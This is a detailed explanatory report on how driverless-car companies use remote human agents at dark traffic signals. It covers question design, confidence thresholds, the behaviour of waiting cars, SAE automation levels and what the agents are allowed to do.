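At a dark signal, the equivalent question would be "Is any lamp lit on the signals facing this car?" The agent can answer from the video, and the ADS can then apply the local rule and watch the traffic itself. The agent needs to be able to reply "yes", "no" or "cannot tell", because otherwise glare on the screen could force a guess.

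"May I go?" is a much worse question than "Is any lamp lit?" To answer it, the agent has to judge whether the signal has failed, whether an officer is in charge, which rule applies, whose turn it is and whether the road is clear. A simple yes doesn't show which of these the agent checked. That yes can also become wrong within a second or two if a cyclist appears, while "no lamp is lit" usually remains true for minutes. A company could therefore safely share that fact, but not permission to go, with the next ten cars approaching the signal.

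The wording of a question can also suggest the answer. An agent who reads "Signal dark, confirm?" may be more inclined to agree than one who is asked what colour the signal is.

Observable facts are less useful when the car is stuck, because no single fact will free it. *Dynamic Collaborative Path Planning for Remote Assistance of Highly-Automated Vehicles* (2023) describes a system in which a stuck car sends suggested next steps with its request for help. Some of these exceed the car's normal operating limits, and the operator decides whether to allow them. This suits a blocked lane, where the operator has to choose a way round. At a dark signal, asking the operator to approve a plan would give them much of the decision to enter the intersection.

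### Asking early and withdrawing the request

A car can get help without adding any delay if it asks early. A car travelling at 30 miles per hour that asks 100 metres before the stop line takes nearly 10 seconds to reach it, braking comfortably over the last 30 metres. An answer that takes five seconds therefore arrives before the car has stopped, so asking is worthwhile whenever the agent would make the car even slightly more reliable.

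When the car asks early, the signal is still small in the image, and a closer look might have made help unnecessary. Asking early therefore produces more requests, which is harmless when agents are free but lengthens the queue when they are busy. The car can reduce this extra load by withdrawing a request once it sees a lit lamp or no longer needs to cross. If nobody has opened the request by then, it takes none of the agents' time.

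According to Waymo, a car that has asked an agent for help keeps using new information while it waits, and usually settles the matter before it needs the agent's answer. This does not show that the car's own answer was right.

The claim also covers every type of request, including checks on whether a car is clean or occupied, and the company withheld the numbers for each type. Dark signals may well be an exception, because Waymo wrote in its filing with the regulator that cars that send a request about one wait until an agent has handled it. If so, few of those requests would resolve themselves, whatever the overall share.

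Waymo's cars also request help when they could confidently proceed, which the company calls a safety redundancy, so the number of requests does not show how often a car could not work out what to do. Waymo has not disclosed how often this happens or how often the cars' confidence is justified.

Waymo acknowledges that it cannot always be certain that help was necessary unless an expert reviews each stop. Replaying the same situation with and without help is one way to find out. Jiang and colleagues did this in simulation for 40 moments from their robot's runs and found that the robot explored 7.7 square metres more on average when a person stepped in. A driverless-car company could also replay its logged requests, but it would have to predict how other drivers would have reacted.

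### How far to trust the confidence score

The rule for when to ask a person depends on the car's true error rate, but the ADS has only a confidence score. The score is calibrated if it matches how often the readings are correct, so that, for example, 99% of the readings scored at 99% are correct. An overconfident ADS will fail to ask in some of the cases where it most needs help.

*Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) showed that Chow's rule is not optimal when the probabilities contain errors. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021) warns against using the rule with scores estimated from data, as a car's scores must be. The 2000 paper proposes a separate threshold for each class. A car could use a higher threshold for accepting "dark" than for accepting "red", because wrongly classifying a signal as dark can send the car into moving traffic.

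Saketos and colleagues measured how much worse decisions can be when they rely on inaccurate confidence scores. Their language models answered each question 20 times, and the share of matching answers served as the confidence score. On medical exam questions, the larger model was right only 79% of the time even when all 20 answers matched. A policy that treated the scores as accurate fell short of the best possible policy by 20 to 65 times as much as one that learned the real accuracy from experts' answers.

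A car's error rate at dark signals is much harder to measure, because it should be so low. If no errors occur in *n* independent trials, the true rate is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence, so showing that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 crossings without an error. Waymo reported that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals on the day of the San Francisco blackout. Even if every crossing had been correct and unaided, they would only show that the rate was below about 1 in 2,300. But some of the cars had an agent's help, and crossings in one city on one day are far from independent.

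### Keeping or retiring mandatory checks

With so little evidence, a new service has good reason to check every dark signal. Saketos and colleagues built the same caution into their algorithm. It initially treats the language model as always wrong, and relies on it more only as experts' answers accumulate. A less cautious version can overestimate the model's accuracy after a few lucky answers, stop consulting the experts and so never correct the error.

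Mandatory checks are also manageable at first, because a small fleet rarely sends its agents more requests than they can handle. Each answer gives the company a labelled example of a rare event. Waymo says that it introduced its confirmation checks "out of an abundance of caution" during early deployment, and that they worked in smaller outages. At a city hearing in March 2026, its product director Chinmay Jain also described the system's "cautious approach" to fully dark signals, according to The Voice of San Francisco.

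The case for asking a person weakens as the software improves and the fleet grows. In the worked example, an agent prevents one error in every 12,500 requests. At 10 seconds per request, preventing one error takes about 35 hours of work. An agent who approves thousands of correct readings in a row may also stop looking closely. Koopman described the blackout to Fortune as an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars, which fits a check that the company had kept from its early days. Waymo said afterwards that it was refining the checks to match its current scale.

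A driverless-car company can keep learning without live checks by having staff label recorded approaches the next day, when no car is waiting. Saketos and colleagues assume that nobody learns the right answer unless the system consults an expert at the time. Once the software is reliable, a live check is worthwhile only if it prevents enough errors.

Retiring the checks one situation at a time makes more sense than retiring them all at once. A car could go without asking if the company has confirmed a power cut, every signal head is in clear view and unlit, and drivers on the cross street are taking turns. It should still ask if the signal looks dark but cross traffic isn't slowing. A major software update may justify bringing some checks back for a while, because crossings made with the old version are weaker evidence of how the new one will behave.

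## Choosing what the car does while it waits

Koopman argues in *Laundering Accountability with Embodied AI* that a machine that has requested help needs a safe holding pattern until a person can resolve the problem. An aircraft can circle, but a car at a traffic signal has no option as good, because almost anywhere it stops, other road users will want to get past.

### The first ten seconds

Suppose a car travelling at 25 miles per hour (11.2 metres per second) sends its request 80 metres before the stop line. If it brakes gently, at 2 metres per second squared, it needs about 31 metres to stop. It can cover the other 49 metres without slowing, which takes about 4.4 seconds. Braking takes another 5.6 seconds, so the car stops about 10 seconds after sending the request.

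How quickly the agent needs to reply depends on the answer. If the signal is working and green, a reply within 4.4 seconds lets the car carry on without slowing. If the reply takes seven seconds, the car is 9 metres from the line and has slowed to 13 miles per hour. If the signal is dark, a car in California has to stop anyway, so the agent has at least 10 seconds, or 18 if two other cars go first and take four seconds each.

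The car should start braking on time even if the operator's answer seems imminent. Braking one second late requires a deceleration of 3.1 metres per second squared, and braking two seconds late requires 7.1, which is an emergency stop. Easing down to 15 miles per hour as soon as the car asks for help gains little, because it delays the car's arrival at the stop line by only about two seconds.

### Options at each position

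The car can hold its position, proceed under the local rule for dark signals, clear the intersection, pull over or take another route. The risk of each depends on where the car is.

| Action | Approaching | At the stop line | Inside the intersection | Queued behind a stopped car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold | Too early; a sudden stop may cause a rear-end crash | Safe at first, but a queue builds up | Blocks cross traffic and may be hit from the side | Fine if the queue is moving |
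| Proceed under the dark-signal rule | Only after stopping at the line | Right if the signal is dark, dangerous if it is working | Already under way | Only on reaching the line |
| Clear the intersection | Does not apply | Check for room on the far side before entering | Usually the safest choice | Stay out until there is room beyond |
| Pull over | Easiest here, if there is kerb space | Hard, except from the kerb lane | Only after reaching the far side | Possible if the car left a gap in front |
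| Take another route | Easy if there is a side street first | A right turn may be possible | Leave by whichever exit is clear | Usually boxed in |

A car that is still approaching the signal has the most options. It can turn into a side street or find a parking space, and it still has time to check for cyclists first. A detour works well around a single broken signal but badly in a power cut, when the next signal is probably dark too.

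Holding at the stop line is the natural choice for the first few seconds, since drivers behind expect the car to stop. The risk grows if the car doesn't move when it is its turn to go. Other drivers can't tell whether it is giving way or stuck, and some will pull round it into the intersection.

The car can sometimes turn right without waiting for an answer. After a full stop in California, a driver may turn right at a dark signal, or at a plain red light unless a sign forbids it. A car in the right-hand lane can therefore leave legally without knowing whether the signal is red or dark. It must still give way to pedestrians and to cross traffic, which may have a green light. It must also wait if the signal normally shows a red arrow or an officer has told it to.

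A remote agent is usually too slow to help a car that is already inside the intersection. A car that accelerates steadily from a standstill and takes four seconds to cross reaches the halfway point after 2.8 seconds and needs only another 1.2 to finish. If it stops there to request help, it stays in the path of cross traffic until the agent replies. Once inside, it should stop only for an officer or an immediate hazard, such as a pedestrian in its path. The better safeguard is to stay out of the intersection until there is room for the whole car on the far side.

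Cars sometimes wait in the wrong place. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the law professor Bryant Walker Smith wrote that Waymo's cars appeared to have stopped in intersections as well as in traffic lanes during the San Francisco blackout. Some were also blocking other robotaxis.

A queued car can't use an answer about the signal until it reaches the front, so it first has to deal with the vehicle ahead. That vehicle may be waiting its turn, or it may be a broken-down lorry or another driverless car waiting for an answer. If the vehicle ahead stays put while drivers on the other streets take several turns each, it is probably stuck. Passing it may mean using the oncoming lane, which is a separate decision with its own risks. A car that stops a few metres back leaves itself enough room to steer out.

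### A time limit for each step

A company can arrange these choices in a sequence, so that the car always has a next step if a request goes unanswered. The times below are illustrative and start from the request at 80 metres.

| Seconds since the request | What the car does without an answer |
|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | Keeps its speed and looks for a lit lamp |
| 4 to 10 | Brakes gently to the stop line |
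| 10 to 30 | Waits its turn, and goes if its own evidence is strong enough |
| 30 to 60 | Marks its request as urgent, and turns right or pulls over if that is safe |
| 60 to 120 | Switches on its hazard lights and keeps looking for a way out of the lane |
| After 120 | Treats the trip as interrupted, while the company sends staff |

The last limit matches the minimum length of what California's utilities regulator calls a "stoppage event". According to Waymo, this is a stop of at least 120 seconds in which the car cannot proceed without outside help.

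No step in this sequence lets the car enter the intersection just because time has run out, since an agent's failure to respond is not evidence that the signal is dark. Waiting does give the car more evidence from the cross traffic, because most working signals complete a full cycle within two minutes.

The confidence required for the car to enter also depends on how much harm waiting causes. If the queue behind the car makes waiting five times as harmful, the 99% threshold from the earlier calculation falls to about 95%. The company should set a minimum threshold, because otherwise a long enough queue would justify entering at very low confidence.

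An officer's order to stop overrides the whole sequence, however long the car has waited.

### No answer and no connection

A request for help may go unanswered because every agent is busy or because the connection has dropped. The car can distinguish the two by exchanging a short message with the control centre every second or so. An answer may still come if the agents are busy, but if the connection has dropped there is no point in waiting, and the car can immediately act on its own evidence or get out of the lane.

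Four companies described their plans in replies to Markey. The entry for an unanswered Waymo request comes from Waymo's filing with the California regulator.

| Company | If no remote help comes | If the connection drops |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Makes a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway | The same |
| Motional | Stays stopped if nobody can solve the problem remotely, and staff may go to it | Moves to a safe position or keeps one, and stops |
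| Nuro | Not stated | Comes to "a safe state" |
| Waymo | Waits, at a dark signal | Keeps driving until it finds a suitable place to pull over |

Aurora's commitment is the broadest. Interiano wrote that a truck's safety should not depend on getting a reply, and his phrase "for whatever reason" covers both a busy agent and a lost connection. However, his example is a freeway, where a truck can usually pull onto a shoulder. Motional's cars normally stop before asking for help, so a lost connection changes little, but they may already be blocking a lane. Nuro does not define its safe state. None of the four gives a time limit.

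Waymo's cars are supposed to drive on and park if they lose their connection, but during the blackout some stayed at dark signals while they waited for busy agents. Those lanes might have cleared sooner if the cars had lost contact completely. Waymo could close this gap in its plans by having cars treat a request that goes unanswered for a set time as a lost connection.

A power cut can disable traffic signals and disrupt the mobile network at the same time. Smith (2026), in *Answers to the Democratic Questions for the Record*, pointed out that a federal advisory committee had warned of this a year before the blackout. The committee had described driverless cars failing at broken signals and stopping in dangerous places because a power cut or heavy phone use had slowed their communications.

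The connection can also fail halfway through a manoeuvre. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (Brettin, Salem and colleagues, 2026) considers a car that relies on a remote operator to get through roadworks outside its operational design domain. If the connection fails there, the ADS may not be able to stop the car safely because it was not designed for those conditions. The paper proposes allowing remote operation only where a separate system, built for the purpose, can still carry out a minimal risk manoeuvre without the connection.

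Remote assistance carries less of this risk than remote driving, because the ADS is driving throughout. The same principle still applies at a dark signal, where a car should enter the intersection on an agent's advice only if it could finish crossing without further advice.

### How stopping can cause harm

Braking is hazardous if another vehicle is close behind. Brettin and colleagues describe an earlier simulation, by several of the same researchers, in which a remotely driven car loses its connection on a city street and brakes in a straight line with another vehicle following. The researchers varied how hard the car braked and how quickly the driver behind reacted, and concluded that this fallback was unsafe under their assumptions.

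A driverless car that loses its connection should usually slow down gently, unless there is something in front of it, because a driver behind may be unable to stop in time if it brakes hard. For example, suppose both cars are travelling at 25 miles per hour, one second apart, and the driver behind takes 1.5 seconds to react. If the front car brakes at 2 metres per second squared, the driver behind has to brake at about 2.5 to avoid a collision, which is easy. If the front car brakes at 6, the driver behind would have to brake at about 13, but tyres on a dry road allow only about 8.

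The danger continues after the car has stopped. In March 2026 a Waymo car blocked an ambulance on its way to a mass shooting in Austin. A police officer got into the car and drove it out of the way, according to Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026). This was possible only because the car had a steering wheel, which Zoox's vehicles lack. Smith told senators that emergency workers should be able to operate such vehicles directly, with safeguards. Riders are also at risk if they get out in a live lane, since they may step into traffic. Waymo advises them to stay buckled in when a car cannot proceed but leaves them free to get out.

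Tandon and colleagues list the Austin case and ten other entries in a table of "AV stopping incidents". Seven of the 11 describe vehicles that stopped suddenly or in the wrong place, including a delivery robot that held up a fire engine. Pulling over can also leave a car in a bad position. In another entry, several driverless cars in Austin pulled over because of severe weather and partly blocked traffic, including at a ramp.

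The other four entries mainly concern vehicles that kept moving or started moving when they should have stayed still. One is the 2023 crash in San Francisco in which a human driver hit a pedestrian and a Cruise robotaxi then ran her over. Tandon and colleagues write that the robotaxi's sudden stop made the harm worse. But as Smith told the senators, the car then dragged her about 20 feet. It was trying to pull over, when staying where it was would have been safest. A car that has just hit something, or cannot tell what is beneath it, should not move to find a better place to stop.

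The table cannot show how often stopping causes harm. Tandon and colleagues took their cases from news reports and public records, and five of the 11 entries come from a single hearing in the California Assembly. They hope the sample is representative, though they acknowledge that it is small and that companies and public bodies report incidents inconsistently. But people rarely report a stop that bothers nobody. Waymo's cars made more than 160,000 remote assistance stops in California in one quarter of 2026, and most of those probably attracted no attention. The cases are good evidence that a stationary car can do serious harm, but they don't show that moving would have been safer on average.

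### Does a car that waits in its lane belong at Level 3?

SAE's levels of automation depend partly on who handles problems. At Level 3, the ADS drives, but a person must be ready to take over when it asks. At Level 4, the ADS has to reach a minimal risk condition by itself. The boundary between the two levels therefore depends on which stops count as a minimal risk condition.

Smith argues in a Stanford CIS essay (2022) that SAE's definition is too loose because it lets the minimal risk condition vary with what the ADS can do. An ADS that can only stop in its own lane, and always manages to, would reach its minimal risk condition every time and so qualify as Level 4. But the standard example of a Level 3 system also stops the car, often in its lane, when the driver fails to take over. On this reading, any Level 3 system that stops reliably becomes Level 4, and Level 3 disappears as a separate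 category.

Smith's solution is to split the term in two. The "attainable" minimal risk condition is the state the car can actually reach, given the limits of the ADS, the rest of the vehicle and the road. The "expected" condition is the state it should reach given the limits of the vehicle and the road, but ignoring those of the ADS. The essay gives three examples:

- A driveshaft breaks in heavy traffic and the car cannot reach the shoulder. A stop in the lane is both attainable and expected.
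- A blizzard or crash blocks a narrow road for everyone. A stop in the lane is again both.
- The car hits a deer and loses the sensors it needs to check the way to the shoulder. A stop in the lane may be all it can attain, but the expected condition is a stop on the shoulder.

The ADS fails after the car hits the deer, because the road and the rest of the vehicle would have allowed a better stop. Smith adds that one such failure does not mean the system is badly designed or wrongly classified.

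At a minimum, the expected condition requires a Level 4 car to stop outside active traffic lanes unless the vehicle or its surroundings make that impossible. Smith concedes that separating the ADS from the rest of the vehicle is hard. A brake actuator, for instance, could belong to either, especially in a vehicle designed to be driverless from the start.

At a dark signal, the vehicle is usually working properly and road conditions usually allow it to cross or pull over, so a car that waits in its lane indefinitely does not meet Smith's minimum standard. Discussing the blackout, Smith said he did not know what Waymo's system does while it waits. He would call it Level 4 if it keeps moving safely or reaches a minimal risk condition, but he thinks Level 3 is arguably the better fit if it just stops and waits in a live lane where a human driver would have kept going.

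The best reply is that a waiting car hasn't started a fallback. *Intelligent transport systems* (ISO 23793-1, 2024) reserves minimal risk manoeuvres for when the ADS cannot continue driving. Temporary stops inside the operational design domain count as ordinary driving. A car at a stop line is still monitoring traffic and can still move, so on this view it is still at Level 4, just like a car waiting at a red light. Calling it Level 3 would also imply that someone is ready to take over the driving, which Waymo's remote agents cannot do.

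This reply is convincing for a 10-second wait but much weaker for a 10-minute one. ISO's example of a temporary stop is one caused by changing environmental conditions, such as a cloudburst, which will pass without anyone's help, whereas a car that stays stopped until an agent answers needs a person to end the wait.

A better test of Level 4 is whether the car can end the wait safely by itself. If it can cross using its own evidence or get out of the lane, it meets the purpose of Level 4 however often it asks for help. A car that would sit in the lane until somebody answered depends on people in a way Level 4 is supposed to exclude. Koopman suggests that a car drops to Level 2 while it asks for help. His suggestion is also based on this dependence, although he stresses the agent's part in the driving rather than where the car stops.

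### The revision of SAE J3016

The levels come from J3016, SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021). Brettin and colleagues still used this April 2021 edition in 2026. According to SAE International's *SAE revises levels of driving automation* (2021), SAE and ISO released the edition together, clarifying the difference between Levels 3 and 4 and adding terms for remote support. It did not include the floor that Smith wants.

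Smith wrote in December 2025 that he had spent four years pushing for the floor, and that "minimal risk condition" might soon become "mitigated risk condition". He regretted the change. The new term sets a weaker standard, since a company can mitigate a risk without bringing it close to the minimum.

SAE already uses the new term in its international work. SAE International's *ADS* (2026) is an April proposal to a United Nations group drafting rules for automated driving. It concerns when companies must report that a car failed to reach a mitigated risk condition. SAE argues that the rules do not require a report if the car reaches the condition in an unsafe place, and that they do not define an "unsafe stop location". A car that stopped across a fire station's exit could therefore count as a success. Smith's floor would provide part of the missing definition, but it is unclear whether the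 next edition of J3016 will include it.

### Leaving a minimal risk condition

Whether a stop counts as a minimal risk condition also affects how the car resumes driving. Under ISO 23793-1, the ADS cannot automatically return to normal driving once a minimal risk manoeuvre starts. *Automated vehicles* (Kröger and Brettin, 2026) reports that the standard always requires human interaction before the car resumes.

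The company therefore has to decide whether a wait at a dark signal counts as a temporary stop or a minimal risk condition. If it is a temporary stop, the car can leave as soon as it has enough evidence, but critics can say that it never reached the safe state Level 4 requires. If it is a minimal risk condition, a person has to release the car. If a fleet's cars entered this state after every unanswered request, agents who were already behind would also have to release each car. The car should therefore try to resolve the situation or get out of the lane before it enters a minimal risk condition.

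Kröger and Brettin argue that most research stops too early, at the moment the car comes to rest. They list nearly 30 reasons for a minimal risk manoeuvre, grouped into failures within the operational design domain, cases where the car reaches that domain's limits, and events the designers did not expect. After the manoeuvre, a remote operator has to decide whether the car should stay, rejoin traffic or "limp" to a better place with reduced abilities.

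The right choice depends on why the car stopped and where. If a fault has stopped it in a city lane, the operator should try to move it aside, unless moving would add to the risk. If it stopped because it reached the edge of its operational design domain, the operator must judge whether a slow move to the side is safe even though the ADS was not designed for those conditions. If the car is on a hard shoulder beside an ordinary road, the operator usually has time to send somebody.

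Moving can also be dangerous. The connection may drop halfway and leave the car in a worse place, a faulty car may swerve, or drivers who have got used to a stationary car may not expect it to pull out. Kröger and Brettin write that in some cases both staying and moving may be unacceptable. They suggest that a car should perhaps not drive at all where its fallback could leave it in such a position, or that it should travel a little further before stopping.

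To explore such decisions, they drew "scenario trees", which start from a cause and branch at yes-or-no questions, such as whether the car can still move. They covered five of the causes in two brainstorming sessions with at most eight participants. The trees can reveal a missing step in a company's plan, but they have no probabilities, so they cannot show which choice is safer. The analysis is limited to privately owned cars. Kröger and Brettin note that a fleet brings further problems, such as too little room at the roadside for several vehicles.

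European Union rules allow a car to leave a minimal risk condition only after self-checks or an operator confirm that the cause has gone. At a dark signal, the length of the wait can therefore depend on how the company describes the cause. If the cause is the dark signal itself, the car may have to wait hours for the power to return, but if it is that the ADS did not know what controlled the intersection, one reliable answer to that question removes it.

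Before moving off, the car still needs to check its sensors and position, and look for anyone who has walked in front of it or begun directing traffic. It should then switch off its hazard lights, signal and wait a few seconds, so that drivers who have been steering round it have time to notice that it is about to move.

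## Setting what the remote agent may do

A remote agent could do anything from reporting the colour of a traffic light to steering the car across the intersection. The company has to decide in advance how much the agent may do, because that determines who must avoid a collision, how fast the connection needs to be and what the agent has to see.

### Five powers

| Power | Who avoids a collision | What it offers at a signal |
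|---|---|---|
| Answer a question | The ADS | Tells the car whether a lamp is lit or an officer is in charge |
| Approve a plan | The ADS, but the agent shares the decision to enter | Lets the car treat the intersection as an all-way stop |
| Draw a path | The ADS, as it follows the path | Takes the car round a stalled vehicle or along a police diversion |
| Order a short, slow movement | The ADS if its collision checks stay on, otherwise the agent | Moves the car off a crossing, or forward for a better view |
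| Drive | The remote driver | Gets a stuck car out of the intersection |

Even answering a question is hard to classify. SAE's definitions make recognising objects part of the driving task, which the ADS has to perform itself. *Taxonomy on Remote Human Input Systems* (2021) says that, on a strict reading, a remote assistant could identify an object but could not pass the answer to the ADS. The same would apply to an agent who reports an unlit lamp. The paper counts such systems as remote assistance anyway. This is sensible, since the strict reading would forbid the kind of help that leaves most to the car, although the agent's answer does replace part of the car's own perception.

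An agent who approves a plan makes more of the decision than one who only reports the signal's colour and leaves the car to decide whether to go. *Remote Guidance for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), a patent application published by the European Patent Office, describes a car that cannot determine a signal's colour. The car stops, sends the agent a picture or video of the signal, and then stays or proceeds as the agent advises. The agent is in effect telling the car whether it may go.

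An agent rarely needs to draw a path at a signal, because the map already contains the lanes. Drawing one helps when an officer sends traffic along the wrong side of the road. Wolf and colleagues note that an agent can temporarily extend the operational design domain this way, for example by letting a car cross a solid line, but must then keep watching the car. This takes much longer than answering a question.

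A short movement can be useful when a bus hides the signal and the car would detect it from two metres further on. Wolf and colleagues also describe "remote intervention", in which a person overrides the ADS without driving, for instance by halting the car. Halting a car that is halfway across the junction could leave it in the path of cross traffic.

Remote driving suits a car that has stopped inside the intersection and cannot find a way out, but not a car at the stop line, which can cross by itself once it knows what controls the intersection. However, *Remote Assistance or Remote Driving* (2025) argues that companies often choose remote assistance or remote driving because it fits their system or is available.

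### How the powers fit into a control centre

Wolf and colleagues arranged these powers in a state diagram, which shows the conditions a vehicle can be in and the steps between them. At the start of the day, a worker prepares the vehicle on site. The remote operator tests the connection, switches on the ADS, clears the vehicle to leave and watches it for a while before disconnecting. After that, only the fleet manager monitors it.

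An operator reconnects if the ADS asks for help or the fleet manager notices something odd. If the vehicle then makes a minimal risk manoeuvre, the operator has three options once it has stopped. If the cause has gone, the operator releases the vehicle. If the route is blocked, the operator enters another manoeuvre through either remote assistance or remote driving. If neither is possible, the operator switches off the ADS, and somebody goes out to the vehicle. German law did not allow remote driving when Wolf and colleagues wrote, so their German version leaves it out.

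A dark signal does not fit this diagram well. The operator can watch a moving vehicle but can suggest a manoeuvre only after the vehicle has reached a minimal risk condition. A car that requests help on the approach, or while waiting its turn at the line, has not reached one. A company using the framework would need to add a step in which the operator answers a factual question while the ADS keeps driving. The researchers based the diagram on earlier publications and discussions with experts, and had not yet tested it on the road.

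### What the seven companies allow

The table combines the companies' replies to Senator Edward J. Markey with the answers his staff later obtained for his office's *Remote Back Seat Operators*. The delays are for one-way transmission and exclude the agent's response time.

| Company | What agents may do | Remote driving | One-way delay | Where agents work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Give information and advice | No | Not given | Texas and Pennsylvania |
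| May Mobility | Suggest or approve plans | No | 100 to 140 ms; 500 ms at worst | Michigan |
| Motional | Approve plans, suggest paths, tell a car to move or stop | No | 300 ms from the car, 80 ms to it | Nevada |
| Nuro | Give "limited, structured input" | No | 200 ms | United States |
| Tesla | Give advice, change the path, nudge the car, drive it | Up to 10 mph | Not given | Texas and California |
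| Waymo | Answer questions, suggest paths; a special team can move a stopped car at 2 mph | No, according to Waymo | 150 ms from US centres, 250 ms from abroad | Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines |
| Zoox | Assess the scene, suggest paths | No | 333 ms at worst | United States |

Tesla's agents have the widest powers. Before taking direct control of a car, they can move it a short distance forwards or backwards, change its destination or reboot its systems. One passage in Tesla's letter allows direct control to begin at 2 miles per hour or less, while another requires the car to be stationary. The ADS must also grant access, and the system checks the connection and the state of the car before it accepts commands.

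Waymo's tool is much more limited. A specially trained agent in the United States can prompt a stopped car to move forward at 2 miles per hour, with the steering held at fixed angles, to get it from the nearest lane onto the shoulder of a high-speed road. Waymo told Markey in February 2026 that nobody had used it outside training. It would be little help at a signal, because a car that needs 20 metres to clear an intersection would take 22 seconds at 2 miles per hour, compared with 4.5 seconds at Tesla's limit of 10 miles per hour.

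The 10 mph cap makes mistakes less harmful but doesn't prevent them. Electrek (2026) counted three crashes of Tesla robotaxis under remote control, including one into a metal fence at 8 mph and another into a construction barricade at 9 mph.

The companies that rule out remote driving largely follow the same industry guidance, from the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium (AVSC), part of the SAE organisation. *AVSC Best Practice for ADS Remote Assistance Use Case* (SAE International, 2023) defines remote assistance separately from remote driving and gives examples of events that may trigger a request. Interiano wrote that Aurora led the work on the definitions and conforms to them. Waymo had the certification company TÜV SÜD audit its remote assistance in 2025, partly to check that it did not amount to remote driving, and says the audit confirmed that it follows the AVSC practice.

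Under the AVSC practice, assistants have no safety-critical role, so they do not have to notice a danger and step in. Koopman told AutoVision News, for *AVSC Best Practice Defines Differences Between Remote Assistance & Remote Driving*, that frequent requests would therefore raise a company's costs without making its cars less safe. He sees the danger in a car that cannot interpret its situation and doesn't request help. His argument fits the AVSC's example, in which a car requests confirmation before following temporary markings onto a shoulder. It is less convincing at a signal, where a wrong answer can send the car into moving traffic and a late one can leave it blocking a lane.

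Other definitions set different limits. BSI (2023), the British standards body, excludes "any immediate safety critical interventions" from remote assistance. DGITM (2024), a directorate of the French transport ministry, explains that European Union rules bar a "remote intervention operator" from driving a fully automated vehicle. But ISO (2025), the international standard for low-speed automated vehicles on fixed routes, lets a remote person drive temporarily.

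### Network delay and the age of the picture

A remote driver reacts to a picture that is already out of date, and each command takes time to reach the car. Motional's delays total 0.38 seconds, so a remotely driven car would travel 5 metres further before braking at 30 miles per hour, and 1.7 metres further at 10 miles per hour, than one with an equally alert driver on board. Delay also makes steering harder, because the driver corrects for where the car was and can easily overcorrect.

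Markey's staff cite research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. *Introducing ROADS* (Colley, Westhauser and colleagues, 2025) cites other work that considered remote takeover safe only below 10 miles per hour or after the car had pulled over. Tesla's speed cap fits that advice, but Tesla, the company for which delay figures matter most, gave Markey none.

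Network delay is a small part of the time a confirmation takes. If an agent needs five seconds to look and answer, the picture is 5.3 seconds old when the reply reaches a Waymo car from an American centre, and 5.5 seconds old when it comes from abroad. If the agent sees a green light that lasts 30 seconds in all, the chance that it has changed by the time the car receives the answer is about 18% in both cases. If the agent took two seconds instead of five, the chance would fall to about 8% with the same network delay.

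The company should therefore attach to each answer the time the picture was taken, and make answers about the light's colour expire almost at once. Even an answer that no lamp is lit can become wrong if the power returns before it reaches the car, so a car that then sees a lit lamp should discard the answer.

Markey's staff argue that every millisecond counts when a driverless car needs guidance, and that a slow link could leave it acting on old information. They also acknowledge that no research or federal standard has identified the delay at which remote assistance becomes dangerous. Waymo told the senator that its requests are not meant for avoiding collisions, which the ADS does itself. Waymo's argument is stronger on transmission times, but the agent's information can still be out of date if the request waits in a queue and the agent sees only the original image.

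### What the agent needs to see

An agent who checks a signal needs to see every head that faces the car, because one lit lamp can be enough to determine the signal's state. Ordinary video may not be sharp enough. A lamp 30 centimetres wide, seen from 80 metres, spans about a fifth of a degree. In a video 1,280 pixels wide that covers 90 degrees, the lamp is only about three pixels across, and compression can easily erase it. The car should therefore send an enlarged, uncompressed picture of each signal head with the video.

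Earlier research cited by Colley and colleagues found that sharper images take longer to send. This delay is a serious drawback for a remote driver, but for a confirmation, a clear picture of the lamp is well worth an extra half-second. The agent also needs a second or two of recent video, because a flashing lamp can look dark in a still image.

The rest of the scene helps the agent interpret the signal. A view up the cross street shows whether drivers there are taking turns, and a wide view can reveal an officer standing outside the lane ahead. Sound may also help, since officers use whistles, and Zoox's agents can hear what the vehicle hears. A map that marks where each signal head should be would help the agent notice if one is missing from the picture.

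When the agent has to approve a plan, the screen must show the planned path and where the car will stop or give way, because "Proceed" is a different decision for a car turning left across traffic than for one turning right.

### The ROADS experiment

Colley and colleagues compared three ways of guiding a car through road works in a simulator called ROADS. Participants could choose one of up to three paths the car suggested, click a series of points for it to follow, or draw a line by dragging the mouse. In every case the car controlled its own speed and avoided collisions.

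The 23 participants were 18 to 28 years old and had no experience of remote control. They tried each method with one, two, three and four cars needing help at once, which made 12 conditions and 30 requests per person. In each condition they had 120 seconds to get all the cars through. The simulator did not include network delay.

| Method | Workload (20-point scale) | Usability (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
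| Choose a suggested path | 6.1 | 82 |
| Click points | 8.0 | 65 |
| Draw a line | 9.7 | 58 |

Participants clearly preferred choosing a path. With this method, cars also waited least and stayed closest to the middle of the lane. Participants missed more requests as the number of cars grew, and the increase was steepest when they had to draw lines. Across all three methods, the average workload rose from 5.5 with one car to 9.5 with four.

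The paper reports some of its satisfaction results backwards. Its abstract describes choosing a path as less satisfying, and its conclusion is that participants were most satisfied with two cars. But lower scores on the scale mean greater satisfaction, so participants were most satisfied when choosing a path, and more satisfied with one car than with two. The experiment therefore gives no reason to assign an agent two cars at once.

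At both road works and signals, a person gives brief help to a car that keeps driving, and choosing from a few options should be quicker than drawing a path. The hard part at road works is finding a way through, whereas at a signal the way is usually obvious and the agent has to decide whether the car may take it. The simulated road had no cross traffic or signals. One of the suggested paths was also always suitable, so the experiment could not show whether people would notice a bad suggestion. It supports giving agents a few fixed answers for signals, but it cannot show how accurate those answers would be or how many cars an agent could handle.

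### Training, licences and shifts

Colour vision matters more for reading signals than for most other remote assistance tasks. Of the seven companies, only Waymo told Markey that it tests applicants for colour blindness. It also tests their spatial recognition.

Waymo's agents practise on recordings of real events before they earn each certificate. They recertify every six months, and an agent who makes a mistake immediately loses the certificate until they have retrained. Motional trains its agents for about 60 days, including practice on a closed course. May Mobility trains its agents in simulations, then with live vehicles on private roads, and then under supervision on public roads. It also creates new simulations from sessions that an agent could have handled better. Dark signals are rare, so most agents can probably get regular practice with them only by rehearsing recorded examples.

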